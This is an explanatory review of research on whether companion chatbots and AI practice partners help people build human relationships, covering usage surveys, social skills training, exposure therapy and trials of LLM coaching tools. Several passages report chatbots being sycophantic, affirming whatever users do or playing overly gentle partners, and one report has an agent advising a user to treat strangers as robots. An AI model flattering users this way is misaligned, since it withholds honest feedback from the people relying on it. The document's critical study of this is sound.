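# Companion Chatbots as Bridges to Human Relationships

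## What would make a companion chatbot a bridge to other people?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Examples include Replika, an app that launched in 2017 and whose makers market it as a companion, and Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, also counts when someone uses it mainly for company.

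A practice tool has a narrower purpose than a companion chatbot. It lets users rehearse a specific social skill, such as asking for a pay rise or turning down an invitation, and usually gives feedback on how they did. This practice has a natural end, because at some point the user asks for the pay rise. Companionship has no such end, so people disagree about where it leads. Some hope that time with a chatbot can leave a person readier for other people, while others expect the person to stay with the chatbot.

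A bridge design is meant to increase or improve a user's contact with other people while reducing the user's need for the chatbot. A substitute is a chatbot that replaces human contact the user would otherwise have had or sought. A chatbot can be both, because "bridge design" describes what the developer intends and "substitute" describes what happens to the user. A chatbot built as a bridge can still replace human contact for many of its users, and an ordinary companion app built without that aim might improve a particular user's contact with other people and reduce their need for the app.

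### Where the sense of a relationship comes from

Most current companions run on a large language model, software that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The model by itself has no fixed character and no memory of earlier conversations, so developers add both. A persona is a written description (name, history, temperament, way of speaking) that the software gives the model along with the user's message so that it replies in character. On Character.AI, users write their own personas or choose from those written by others, which include romantic partners, mentors and therapists. The software can add memory in much the same way, by saving facts from earlier conversations and including some of them in the model's input, so that on Thursday the chatbot can ask about Tuesday's dentist appointment.

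A chatbot's warmth also matters a lot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studies "relationship-seeking" behaviour, meaning the ways a chatbot invites a personal bond. These include humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

Part of the appeal of companion chatbots is that they differ from humans. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and held 30 interviews. Users of both systems liked that the chatbots were always available and endlessly tolerant, as no friend can be. These qualities make it easier for someone afraid of being judged to practice what they want to say, but they also remove the possibility of judgment from the practice.

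Some companion apps also send unprompted messages, such as a good morning or a question about yesterday's interview. A scheduling program triggers each message, but on the user's phone it looks like a text from a friend who was thinking of them.

Companion chatbots and assistants overlap in practice. Manoli and colleagues found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant. Assistants have also become warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and the scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. People can also see a chatbot as a companion without using it mainly for companionship. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,131 American users of Character.AI for their main reason for using it. Companionship was the main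 reason for 11.8%, but 51% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot freely.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample matched to the UK's adult population. They found that 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

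US figures look lower or similar, depending on the question. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reported that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reported that 20% of adults under 30 get emotional support or advice from chatbots and 7% use them for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

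*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reported a far higher figure, classifying 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users". But its definition includes anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves, as 66% of the group had. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adults online and close to Pew's 4%. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the wording. The British 33% needs the same care because it combines emotional support with company.

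Figures for young people vary just as widely. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reported a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion; about 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that about 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used them "for company or someone to talk to", according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

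Features designed to help users connect with other people would miss nearly everyone in these surveys if only specialist companion apps offered them. In the UK sample, 68% of the people who had sought company or support from AI used general-purpose systems, and 5% used products designed for companionship. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI.

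The other question is who rehearses. In the Elon group, 17% had used AI to role-play scenarios they might face. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, also broke down the answers by sociability. The least sociable people were about twice as likely as the most sociable to use AI when lonely (29% against 15%), but no more likely to use it for role-play (14% against 18%). The role-play gap is small enough to be chance in a sample of 1,000. Still, the survey provides no evidence that the people with the most to gain from practice are more likely to do it.

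### Four links

The bridge idea comes from teaching, where scaffolding is help that the teacher later withdraws, and from anxiety treatment, where exposure is planned, repeated contact with a feared situation. Applied to chatbots, it becomes a four-part claim in which each part depends on the one before.

| Link | How a researcher could measure it |
|---|---|
| Practice builds skill or lowers fear | Observers' ratings of a live conversation; score on a social anxiety questionnaire |
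| The user approaches people more | Conversations started and invitations made, from a daily diary |
| Those contacts go well | Ratings from both people afterwards; over months, loneliness and number of close ties |
| Use of the chatbot falls | Time and messages in the app's logs; distress at losing access |

Owen, an invented user, is 24 and has moved to a new city to work in a hospital laboratory. He eats lunch in his car because he dreads sitting at the staff table. Every evening for a month, he practises small talk with a chatbot.

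Owen's practice with a chatbot may not improve his conversations with people. Each remark he types gets an interested reply, and nothing bad happens if he needs two minutes to think of one. He could become good at typing to a chatbot and still do no better with a stranger than he did a month ago, as rated by an observer on how he listens and what he asks. Asking him whether he feels more confident would miss this. In the Elon survey, 73% said they often or sometimes feel confident after using AI, but nobody knows how long that feeling lasts.

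Or suppose the practice works. Owen can now keep a conversation going, and the table frightens him less, but he still eats in his car. By bedtime he has had company, or something close to it, so he no longer feels the need that might have pushed him towards his colleagues. His diary shows that he starts no more conversations than before. Transfer, which means using a skill with real people after learning it with a chatbot, has failed even though he has the skill. The displacement hypothesis, that chatbots take up time and effort that would have gone to human relationships, predicts this outcome, whereas the stimulation hypothesis predicts more or better human contact.

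Perhaps he does sit down at the table, and it goes badly. Three people are talking at once, and a joke that went over well with the chatbot gets silence. Or his colleagues are unfriendly, which no chatbot can fix. A failure at this point may do harm, since Owen can reasonably conclude that he was right about the car. Anxious people tend to judge their own performance harshly, so a researcher measuring how the lunch went would want the colleague's view as well as Owen's. Standard questionnaires on loneliness and social networks can measure longer-term changes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, adapted the Lubben Social Network Scale to measure how many close ties their respondents had.

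The last kind of failure can look like success because the user does make friends. By spring Owen has two friends at work, but he also spends two hours a night with the chatbot and will not text either friend until it has approved the wording. He has more human contact but needs the software no less than before. It's fair to ask whether that is a problem, but it does not meet the definition of a bridge.

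Logs alone can mislead in the other direction, because people often abandon apps out of boredom. If Owen had deleted his app in the third week, while he still had nobody to eat with, his falling use would have counted in the product's favour. So the same person has to have more contact with other people and use the chatbot less. It also helps to measure how much people need the chatbot separately from how long they use it. Kirk and colleagues did so by asking participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations with the chatbot ended.

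Since each link depends on the one before, the losses multiply. If 60% of users got past each link (an invented figure), about 13%, or one in eight, would get past all four (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13). At 80% per link, about 41% would. In practice the percentages would change over time, because one good lunch lowers the fear of the next, which strengthens the earlier links. Still, a trial that measures only skill or fear tests just one of the four links.

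### What it takes to test the chain

Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants, while social isolation is having few contacts. A person can be lonely at a full table, and someone who sees two people a month can be content. A chatbot might make someone less lonely while their number of contacts stays the same or falls. A study that measured only loneliness would then show a benefit that a study of contacts would not.

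Surveys mostly show correlation, meaning that two things tend to occur together. Zhang and colleagues found that users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, and that those who named it reported lower well-being. Unhappy people may go looking for company, the chatbot may make them unhappier, or something else, such as a move to a new city or depression, may cause both the unhappiness and the chatbot use. The figures fit all three explanations. Gallup's researchers acknowledged the same problem. They found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but, as Gault quotes them, the findings "cannot determine" whether loneliness led them to use AI or the AI influenced their social lives.

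A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people at random to use a chatbot or not. Lonely and sociable people end up spread about evenly across both groups, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. The people who don't get the chatbot are the control group, and the trial measures the chatbot's effect compared with whatever they get instead.

In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 participants to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Comparing the versions shows the effect of warmth. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single conversation, followed by a month without any, and comparing the two trials shows the effect of repeated use. Neither comparison shows how a month with a chatbot differs from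 a month of evenings with other people, because no group spent the month that way. Similarly, a practice tool that works better than a waiting list may be no better than other activities.

Trials often report results as a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. Readers can use it to compare studies that used different questionnaires. If a practice group averages 60 on a social anxiety scale at the end of a trial and the control group averages 70, with a standard deviation of 25, the effect size is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 66% of the practice group are less anxious than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect size applies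 only to the outcome measured, so an effect of 0.4 on social anxiety does not show whether participants spent more time with other people, for example by eating lunch with a colleague.

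## Which parts of social skills training and exposure therapy can a chatbot supply?

Owen may be eating lunch in his car because he doesn't know how to join a conversation that has already started, or because he knows how but is too frightened to try. Psychologists treat the first problem with social skills training, which teaches people what to do around other people, and the second with exposure therapy. Both treatments end with practice among real people. A chatbot can supply much of what comes before that, though how much it achieves depends partly on what makes fear fade.

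### Social skills training

*Analyzing Self-Efficacy and Summary Feedback in Automated Social Skills Training* lists five steps in the usual method: instruction, modelling, role-play, feedback and homework. For instruction, a trainer would break "joining a conversation" into parts for Owen: sit close enough to hear, work out the topic, wait for a pause, add something short. A chatbot can explain this just as well and tailor the explanation to a hospital canteen. The trainer then models the skill by acting it out. A chatbot can write or speak an example, but text can't show the posture and glances that make up much of joining a conversation.

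Chatbots are best suited to rehearsal. A chatbot can play the same colleague dozens of times, at any hour, without taking up another person's time. Feedback is harder for it to provide. A trainer watches the client and remembers last week's mistakes, whereas a chatbot that sees only typed text can comment on the client's wording but can't tell him that he mumbles. If it also tends to affirm whatever he does, which is known as sycophancy, its feedback won't correct much.

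For homework, Owen has to use the skill with a real person and report back. A chatbot can set the task, remind him about it and ask how it went, but it can't provide the colleague he needs to practice with.

Human-led programmes produce gains. Afsharnejad, Black and colleagues (2023), in *The Methodological Quality and Intervention Fidelity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, reviewed 18 trials of social skills groups for autistic adolescents and found a medium overall effect (0.60). Such groups usually have two to six members and meet weekly for 12 to 16 sessions. Most trials scored medium to low on fidelity, which is how closely the trainers followed the programme as designed, and the reviewers considered it unclear how far the findings generalise.

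The gains also look smaller further from the training room. *Social skills group training in children with autism spectrum disorder* cites two earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) in which the young people reported large effects, mostly because they knew more about social behaviour. Parents and outside observers reported small effects, and teachers reported none. Teachers see these children among their classmates, so their reports bear most directly on whether the skills carry over outside training.

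Social skills training also has a long history in schizophrenia, where research shows similar results. *A systematic review of the international published literature relating to quality* (2009) describes a meta-analysis by Pfammatter and colleagues that found an effect of 0.77 on social skills during treatment but only 0.39 on social functioning. After treatment, the figures were 0.52 and 0.32. Another meta-analysis, by Pilling and colleagues, found no clear benefit for social functioning, and Bustillo and colleagues concluded that better skills under assessment did not carry over to life in the community. *EPA guidance on treatment of negative symptoms in schizophrenia* (2021) is somewhat more favourable. It reports a moderate effect of 0.44 on negative symptoms, which include social withdrawal, but six of the 17 trials behind that figure tested something other than skills training.

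Homework seems to be what helps. According to *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia* (2013), patients are more likely to generalise their skills when a programme helps them apply those skills in everyday settings. A chatbot that offers the first four steps but not the fifth would therefore lack the part most closely tied to generalising skills. All this evidence comes from autistic young people and people with schizophrenia, so it may not apply to Owen, who may already have the skills.

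### Scaffolding and fading

A good trainer helps Owen without doing the talking for him. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, called this kind of help scaffolding. They described how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid they could not have finished alone. The tutor caught the child's interest, reduced the number of choices, kept the child working towards the goal, pointed out what mattered, eased frustration and demonstrated. The child had to be able to recognise a solution before producing one. Likewise, Owen needs to be able to tell a good opening remark from a bad one before he can invent his own.

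The idea is closely related to the "zone of proximal development", the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the gap between what a learner can do alone and what the same learner can do with help. Suppose Owen and another new colleague both fall silent at the staff table. Owen starts talking if someone suggests a single question, while his colleague needs a full script. They would score the same on a test of what they can do alone, even though they need different amounts of help.

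Scaffolding also has to be temporary. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces the word "fading" to a 1989 paper by Collins, Brown and Newman. He calls help that never fades "distributed intelligence" rather than scaffolding, because the person and the tool do the task together and the person may never do it alone. That is often fine, since many tasks people do with computers would be impossible without them, but it also describes the Owen who won't text his friends without the chatbot's approval.

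A chatbot could fade its help by offering three opening remarks in the first week, a one-word hint in the second and nothing in the third. A timetable like this is easy to follow, but fading the help when Owen is ready is harder because somebody has to keep checking what he can do unaided. Pea observed that the educational software of his day mostly skipped this check and let learners choose their own level of help, although a learner who needs help with a task is badly placed to judge how much. A language model can respond to what Owen types, but its only information about how he manages at lunch is his own account.

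Scaffolding has less experimental support than its reputation suggests. In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, Hendrick describes the 1978 experiment that compared help adjusted to the child's progress with three less responsive methods. The experiment had 32 children, eight for each method, and Hendrick cites a later review that found no report of a direct replication.

### How exposure therapy works

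In exposure therapy, the therapist and client first list the situations the client fears, ranked from mildly uncomfortable to terrifying. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* calls this list a fear hierarchy and gives an example for social anxiety, with meeting two or three friends near the bottom and a public talk at the top. The client then faces these situations in reality, in imagination or in virtual reality. Owen's list might look like this, though both Owen and the ratings are invented.

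| Step | Fear (0–100) | Owen's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Type small talk to a chatbot for ten minutes | 10 | "I'll run out of things to say." |
| Talk aloud to a chatbot that plays a bored colleague | 25 | "I'll go blank and have to stop." |
| Ask the colleague at the next bench about her weekend | 40 | "She'll give a one-word answer and turn away." |
| Sit at the staff table for ten minutes | 60 | "Nobody will speak to me." |
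| Disagree with someone at the table about a film | 70 | "Everyone will go quiet." |
| Start talking to two strangers at a colleague's party | 85 | "Both will make an excuse within two minutes." |
| Tell a story to a group at the party | 95 | "Someone will cut in and the rest will stop listening." |

Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014), in *Maximizing exposure therapy*, say that for a client with social anxiety, a suitable prediction is that others will ignore or reject him, not "I'll get anxious." Owen probably will be anxious, so a prediction of anxiety would come true. He is 80% sure that both strangers he talks to at the party will make an excuse to leave within two minutes. One does, but the other talks to him about kayaks for a quarter of an hour. Afterwards he writes down what he expected, what happened and what surprised him.

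Psychologists disagree about why this helps. According to the habituation account, a reaction weakens when its trigger keeps coming back, much as people stop noticing a noisy fridge. Owen should therefore stay in each situation until his fear drops, repeat it until it hardly bothers him, and then move up the list. According to the inhibitory learning account, Owen's old link between strangers and rejection survives, but he forms a competing memory that talking to strangers often goes fine. The party then helps because his prediction failed, even if he goes home as nervous as he arrived.

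Craske and colleagues favour the second account. In the studies they cite, the drop in people's fear during exposure did not predict how afraid they were at follow-up. Fear also tends to come back with time, in a new place or after a bad experience, which makes sense if the old memory is still there. But Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023) wrote in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* that causal evidence for the theory "remains elusive". A trial with trauma patients, *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*, also found no immediate advantage from making failed predictions the explicit focus of therapy.

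On either account, a chatbot can help Owen draft the exposure hierarchy, turn "it'll be awful" into a prediction he can check, and go over the result with him that evening. But it should be careful about reassurance. Encouragement just before the party comes easily to a warm chatbot and could work against the exercise. Craske and colleagues advise therapists not to tell clients beforehand that rejection is unlikely or wouldn't be so bad, because a client who already expects things to go well has less to learn when they do.

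### A partner who cannot reject anyone

Whether a chatbot can also be the thing Owen faces is more doubtful. Craske and colleagues draw on the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 formula for how experience changes what a person or animal expects. In simplified form:

change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what was expected)

The feared outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and Owen's learning rate is 0.3 (another invented figure). At the party, he put the chance of the feared outcome at 0.8 and it didn't happen, so his expectation changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.24 and falls to 0.56. With the chatbot, he barely expects rejection, say at 0.05, so a pleasant chat changes his expectation by 0.3 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.015, one-sixteenth as much. Even that small change may apply only to chatbots, because what people learn in exposure is partly tied to the setting where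 they learned it.

The chatbot can also get in the way of real exposure. A safety behaviour is something an anxious person does to feel safe that keeps them from learning that the situation is tolerable. Craske and colleagues list phones among the common examples, along with medication and the presence of another person. Suppose Owen takes his phone to the party with the chatbot open to supply a line if he gets stuck. Because he trusts the phone to protect him, his expectation of the worst is only 0.3. The evening goes well, but in the model, his expectation changes by only 0.3 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.09. His expectation for a party without the phone falls from 0.8 to 0.71, but it could have fallen to 0.56 if he had gone without it.

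The evidence on safety behaviours is mixed. Craske and colleagues cite some trials in which these behaviours weakened exposure and others in which they did no harm. For example, people with a fear of contamination who used hygienic wipes after each exercise had no more return of fear than people who didn't. The usual advice is still to phase safety behaviours out during treatment. Craske and colleagues would prefer to remove them at once, but they recommend a gradual approach because fewer clients drop out that way.

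*Virtual Reality–Based Exposure With 360° Environments for Social Anxiety Disorder* (Ernst, Bouchard and colleagues, 2024) notes that few people with the disorder seek treatment and that many who start it drop out, possibly because of the exposure itself. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)* (Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10–30% of therapies in practice use exposure. For many people, then, the alternative to a chatbot is no exposure at all, so even a weak first step could be worthwhile if it leads to a second.

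The objection also applies to some of Owen's predictions more than others. The first two, that he'll run out of things to say and that he'll go blank, are about himself. A chatbot can test those, especially if it speaks and doesn't give him two minutes to compose each reply. From the third step onwards, every prediction is about how other people will react, and a chatbot's reaction isn't evidence of that.

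Developers could make the simulated partner unpleasant. Craske and colleagues add occasional real rejections to exposure and encourage clients to seek some out, partly because a fear that has faded can return after a single snub. *The Simulation Game*, a review of virtual reality treatments, describes a programme in which seven or eight characters listen to the participant introduce himself. At higher levels they get distracted and chat to each other, and at the hardest level one of them says, "Please introduce yourself correctly." If a chatbot did something similar, Owen would know that nobody had judged him, but he would get some practice at carrying on after a put-down.

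### Evidence from virtual reality

Evidence from virtual reality is the best available reply to the objection, because virtual characters can't really reject anyone either. Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws report that virtual reality exposure works about as well as other exposure treatments for several phobias and anxiety-related conditions, but cannot fully replace real situations. *Virtual reality exposure therapy for social anxiety disorder*, a trial, found no difference between virtual reality and group exposure therapy, and participants were still better a year later than at the start. The researchers said they needed a larger sample to compare the two treatments properly.

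A New Zealand trial comes closer to what a chatbot would do because it involved no therapist. In *A self-guided virtual reality solution for social anxiety*, Lacey, Frampton and Beaglehole (2024) randomly assigned 126 adults with moderate to severe social anxiety disorder to use an app called oVRcome or to wait for it. *Self-guided VR therapy shows promise for managing social anxiety* (Setionago, 2025) describes how users put their phone in a cheap headset and watched 360-degree videos of social situations. After six weeks, scores on the Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, a standard questionnaire, had fallen by 35.7 points in the app group and 2.2 points in the waiting group.

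Lacey and colleagues report an effect size of 1.8, which is very large by the usual convention. They seem to have calculated it using the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores (24.0 points in one group and 13.5 in the other), not of the scores themselves, so comparing it with the 0.60 for skills groups is risky. The 33.5-point gap between the groups is still large.

The trial is good evidence that people can come to report much less fear without meeting anyone who could reject them, which counts against the strict version of the objection. It is weaker evidence that the simulated company caused the change, because the app also taught breathing exercises, ways to reframe thoughts and the reasons for exposure. The trial compared the app with waiting, and about a third of participants had dropped out by week six. Every measure was self-reported, and nobody observed whether participants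 talked to more people. According to Setionago, the gains held at 12 and 18 weeks.

Gains from simulated exposure may also be limited to the situation practised. *Exposure Therapy With Personalized Real-Time Arousal Detection and Feedback* found improvements in fear of public speaking but not in social anxiety overall, perhaps because participants practised only public speaking.

Applying findings from virtual reality to chatbots takes a further step, because a headset shows the user a crowd and a text box doesn't. Of the 23 studies that Bergsnev and Sánchez Laws reviewed, only four involved conversational AI. In an early one, ter Heijden and Brinkman compared automatic replies with replies picked by a therapist. The therapist's choices did not outperform every automatic method for realism or flow, but they gave a stronger sense that the characters were "really listening". In another, Chen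 found no significant difference in English learners' public speaking anxiety between AI feedback in virtual reality, a mobile app and ordinary lectures.

### VChatter and ImaginalExpoBot

Researchers have tried to build exposure therapy around a language model in two systems. One, *VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2024), has a planning agent and conversation partners, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4 with voices and animated faces. The planning agent asks about the user's anxiety, looks for its source and designs a scenario for the day, such as ordering food from a server of the opposite sex. The user pastes the scenario into a second window, where a partner plays the role, and afterwards discusses what happened with the planning agent. The scenarios progress from low to medium to high difficulty, with two days at each level and two partners at once at the hardest level.

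The ten students who took part all scored at least 60 on the Liebowitz scale, the level the researchers treated as likely social anxiety disorder. Their average score on a separate social anxiety questionnaire fell from 57.9 to 52.2, about half a standard deviation. Because the study had no control group, we can't know how much of this drop the software caused. People chosen for high scores tend to score lower the second time anyway, and these students knew what the researchers were hoping for. The study shows that anxious students will complete six sessions like these and feel somewhat better at the end.

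Eight of the ten participants preferred the virtual setting to talking with real people. They liked having time to think, and one felt that a virtual person "wouldn't form a negative impression of me". The participant saw this as a benefit, but it is also the central worry about simulated partners. The developers had instructed the partners to stay gentle even when playing irritable characters, because the anxious people they surveyed beforehand wanted outgoing, gentle agents. One participant complained that the partners in the hardest scenarios were too gentle to be realistic.

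Users could also rewrite a scenario they found too hard, which makes the exercise easier to start but also easier to avoid. The planning agent advised one participant to view strangers as robots, which she found useful. But this is close to a textbook safety behaviour, since someone who gets through a conversation by pretending the other person isn't human learns little about how people respond to her.

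The same survey hints at who would use such a tool. Among its 36 respondents, those with milder anxiety rated the idea of a virtual agent 6.33 out of 7 on average, while those with anxiety scores of 60 or more rated it 4.74. Six people, all in the more anxious group, had almost no interest and said they refused social interaction of any kind.

ImaginalExpoBot avoids the problem of the harmless partner because it does not play the other person in a conversation. It supports imaginal exposure, in which a client writes a detailed account of a feared event and listens to a recording of it every day. Many people find the writing difficult. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the system with five mental health professionals and describe it in *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*. The user picks one of eight situations, such as a party or a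 job interview, and the chatbot asks where it takes place, who is there, what the user sees and hears, and what they feel. After 10 to 15 exchanges, it turns the answers into a script in the second person and present tense ("You step into the crowded room...") and reads it aloud.

Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 used the tool for two weeks and completed 88 exercises, an average of between four and five each. Parties were the most popular choice. One participant said the tool had helped with meeting a new roommate, and another said it had helped with an interview. A third felt that it "just regurgitated what I said to it". The five professionals thought the scripts raised anxiety by a useful amount, but they had helped to design the tool.

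The study can't show whether anyone's social anxiety fell, because Wang and colleagues report no before-and-after scores. Participants also had little anxiety to reduce, since severe cases were excluded for safety and the average score was 20.33 on a scale where 20 or below counts as no social anxiety. Still, the examples users gave were of real situations, one with a roommate and one an interview. The chatbot helped them prepare, and they got the exposure afterward by facing those situations with people.

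## Does practising with AI make people better with other people?

*SocialWise* (2026) describes a role-play system for autistic people. Its 34 early users rated its helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5, and all of them said they would recommend it. Asking people whether they liked a practice tool is the easiest way to evaluate it, but someone can rate a tool highly and still spend no more time with other people.

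Harder tests measure what people do after practising. Some researchers have participants talk to an AI again, some ask human judges to rate a transcript or a video, and a few have participants talk to a real person. The samples are smaller in tests closer to ordinary life. The largest trial with AI partners had 968 participants, while a workplace study had three.

### Performance with an AI partner

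The largest trial taught people to comfort someone in trouble. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 American adults each hold three four-minute text conversations on a website called Lend an Ear. In each conversation, a language model played someone who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. The researchers trained people rather than letting software write the messages because, in earlier studies, people felt less heard once they learned that a sympathetic message had come from an AI.

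What participants did between conversations was assigned at random. The control group went straight on to the next conversation. The others watched two videos by a communication trainer (92 seconds in total), received written feedback from an AI coach, or did both. The feedback was about 120 words long and mostly advised people to acknowledge feelings, hold back advice and ask to hear more. The whole session took around 20 minutes.

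A language model then scored each participant's messages on six habits. People gained points for inviting the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that they had understood. They lost points for giving unrequested advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing the other person's feelings. The videos raised the total score by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98, and the two together by 1.26.

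Kumar and colleagues also counted how many people improved by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. In the control group 2.9% did, compared with 9.0% of those who watched the videos, 21.6% of those with the coach and 26.3% of those with both. Only about one in five people with the coach met this standard, despite its large average effect, because a four-minute chat is a rough measure of skill. A person has to improve a great deal before the change exceeds measurement error.

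The bigger problem is that the same model, GPT-4o, played the person in trouble, coached the participant and marked the result. The coaching and marking also used the same six habits, so participants were partly learning the marking criteria. They did at least apply them in their own words. Only 1.3% of the coached group's later conversations contained a whole sentence recommended by the coach, although 26% contained a shorter borrowed phrase such as "tell me more".

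Everyone in Lend an Ear practised, and the control group hardly improved. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at practice without coaching. For their trial, they recruited 94 people with some background in psychology, social work or a similar field but less than a year of counselling experience. The trainees used CARE, a training system in which language models play patients. Each trainee had a ten-minute chat with one patient, practised for 20 minutes with another and finished with a ten-minute chat with a third. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could read AI feedback on each of their replies.

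Software then measured the share of each trainee's messages that showed strong empathy. Between the first chat and the last, this share fell by 9.6 percentage points among trainees who only practised (an effect of −0.52). It rose by 5.4 points among those who also got feedback, though that rise could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was clear (0.72). Part of the fall may have happened because the last patient drew less empathy from everyone, but both groups met the same patients, so this wouldn't explain the difference between them.

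The feedback group also asked better questions and got better at reflecting back what the patient had said, but the groups' changes on those two skills did not differ significantly. The trial's evidence for feedback therefore comes from empathy. The trial had no group without AI. It also shares a weakness with Lend an Ear, because Louie and colleagues trained the scoring software on much the same expert comments that had shaped the feedback.

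### Why feedback may matter more than repetition

Louie and colleagues attribute the fall in empathy to how they built the simulated patients. Experienced counsellors had written rules for the patients, such as doubting encouragement and resisting suggestions. The patients resisted when trainees offered quick solutions, and both groups reduced their inappropriate suggestions by almost the same amount (5.9 and 5.5 percentage points). But the patients replied to warm and cold messages in much the same way. Trainees who had only those replies to learn from had no reason to stay warm, and some spent the session rewording the same solution to win the patient over.

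A simulated partner can teach only what its designers have built into its reactions. In *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Louie similarly argues that users won't learn to resolve conflicts if the practice partner is too cooperative and sycophantic, as language models tend to be.

Repetition might still be enough if people could judge their own performance, but they seem to be bad at it. After their Lend an Ear conversations, 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scoring model rated 9% that highly. The model may have been too harsh, but that alone wouldn't explain why people's ratings of themselves had almost no relation to their scores, since harsh scoring would lower everyone's score without changing who ranked highest.

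In CARE, too, trainees who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening and reflecting (an effect size of 0.44) while their empathy fell. This is a problem for using confidence to measure whether a practice tool works, and it makes the confidence people report after using AI, as in the Elon survey, hard to interpret.

Feedback also gives people examples to copy. CARE suggested alternative replies, and trainees who saw more suggestions with strong empathy showed more of it in their last chat. The same was not true of questions or reflections. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups because trainees' own messages determined which suggestions they saw.

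Some of the apparent benefit of personal feedback may come from knowing the rules. In Lend an Ear, 92 seconds of video, the same for every viewer, had more than half the coach's effect. Neither trial had a group that learned the rules without practising, so neither can show how much the practice added. The trials also lasted only 20 and 75 minutes, and someone who practised for months without a coach might do better than these participants or might settle into bad habits.

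In a longer trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) gave 25 students in a graduate psychotherapy course a spoken version of CARE for five weeks. The trial was micro-randomised, which means the software picked one of four review exercises at random after every practice session, rather than assigning each student to one at the start. The exercises asked students to reflect on either the whole session or particular lines, with or without AI feedback.

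Students found AI feedback most useful when they also had to compare it with their own lines. They rated this exercise 5.90 out of 7, against 4.61 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback. In the next session, however, they asked fewer strong questions. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying other techniques. The result could also be due to chance, since the trial compared several exercises on four skills.

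Students in the classroom also skipped most of the reflection exercises when unsupervised. They completed the line-by-line reflection 16 times out of 88 and the whole-session reflection once out of 48. Some found the feedback repetitive after a few weeks because it covered only basic listening skills, which they had already studied. A tool designed to phase itself out would have moved on to other skills or stopped by then.

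### Ratings by human judges

Scores given by software matter only if people agree with them. Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of Lend an Ear conversations and asked which would make someone in trouble feel more heard. When the scores differed by one point, people picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, barely above chance. They picked it 73% of the time when the difference was five points, and 93% when it was ten.

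The coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues say that an observer would therefore prefer the conversation held after training about two-thirds of the time. Their statistical model puts the figure at about 58%, since it predicts 51% agreement for a one-point difference and 65% for a five-point difference. The raters also never compared coached people with uncoached people, because the researchers had chosen the conversations to cover the full range of scores. The coaching probably does produce messages that people prefer, but an observer would often miss the difference.

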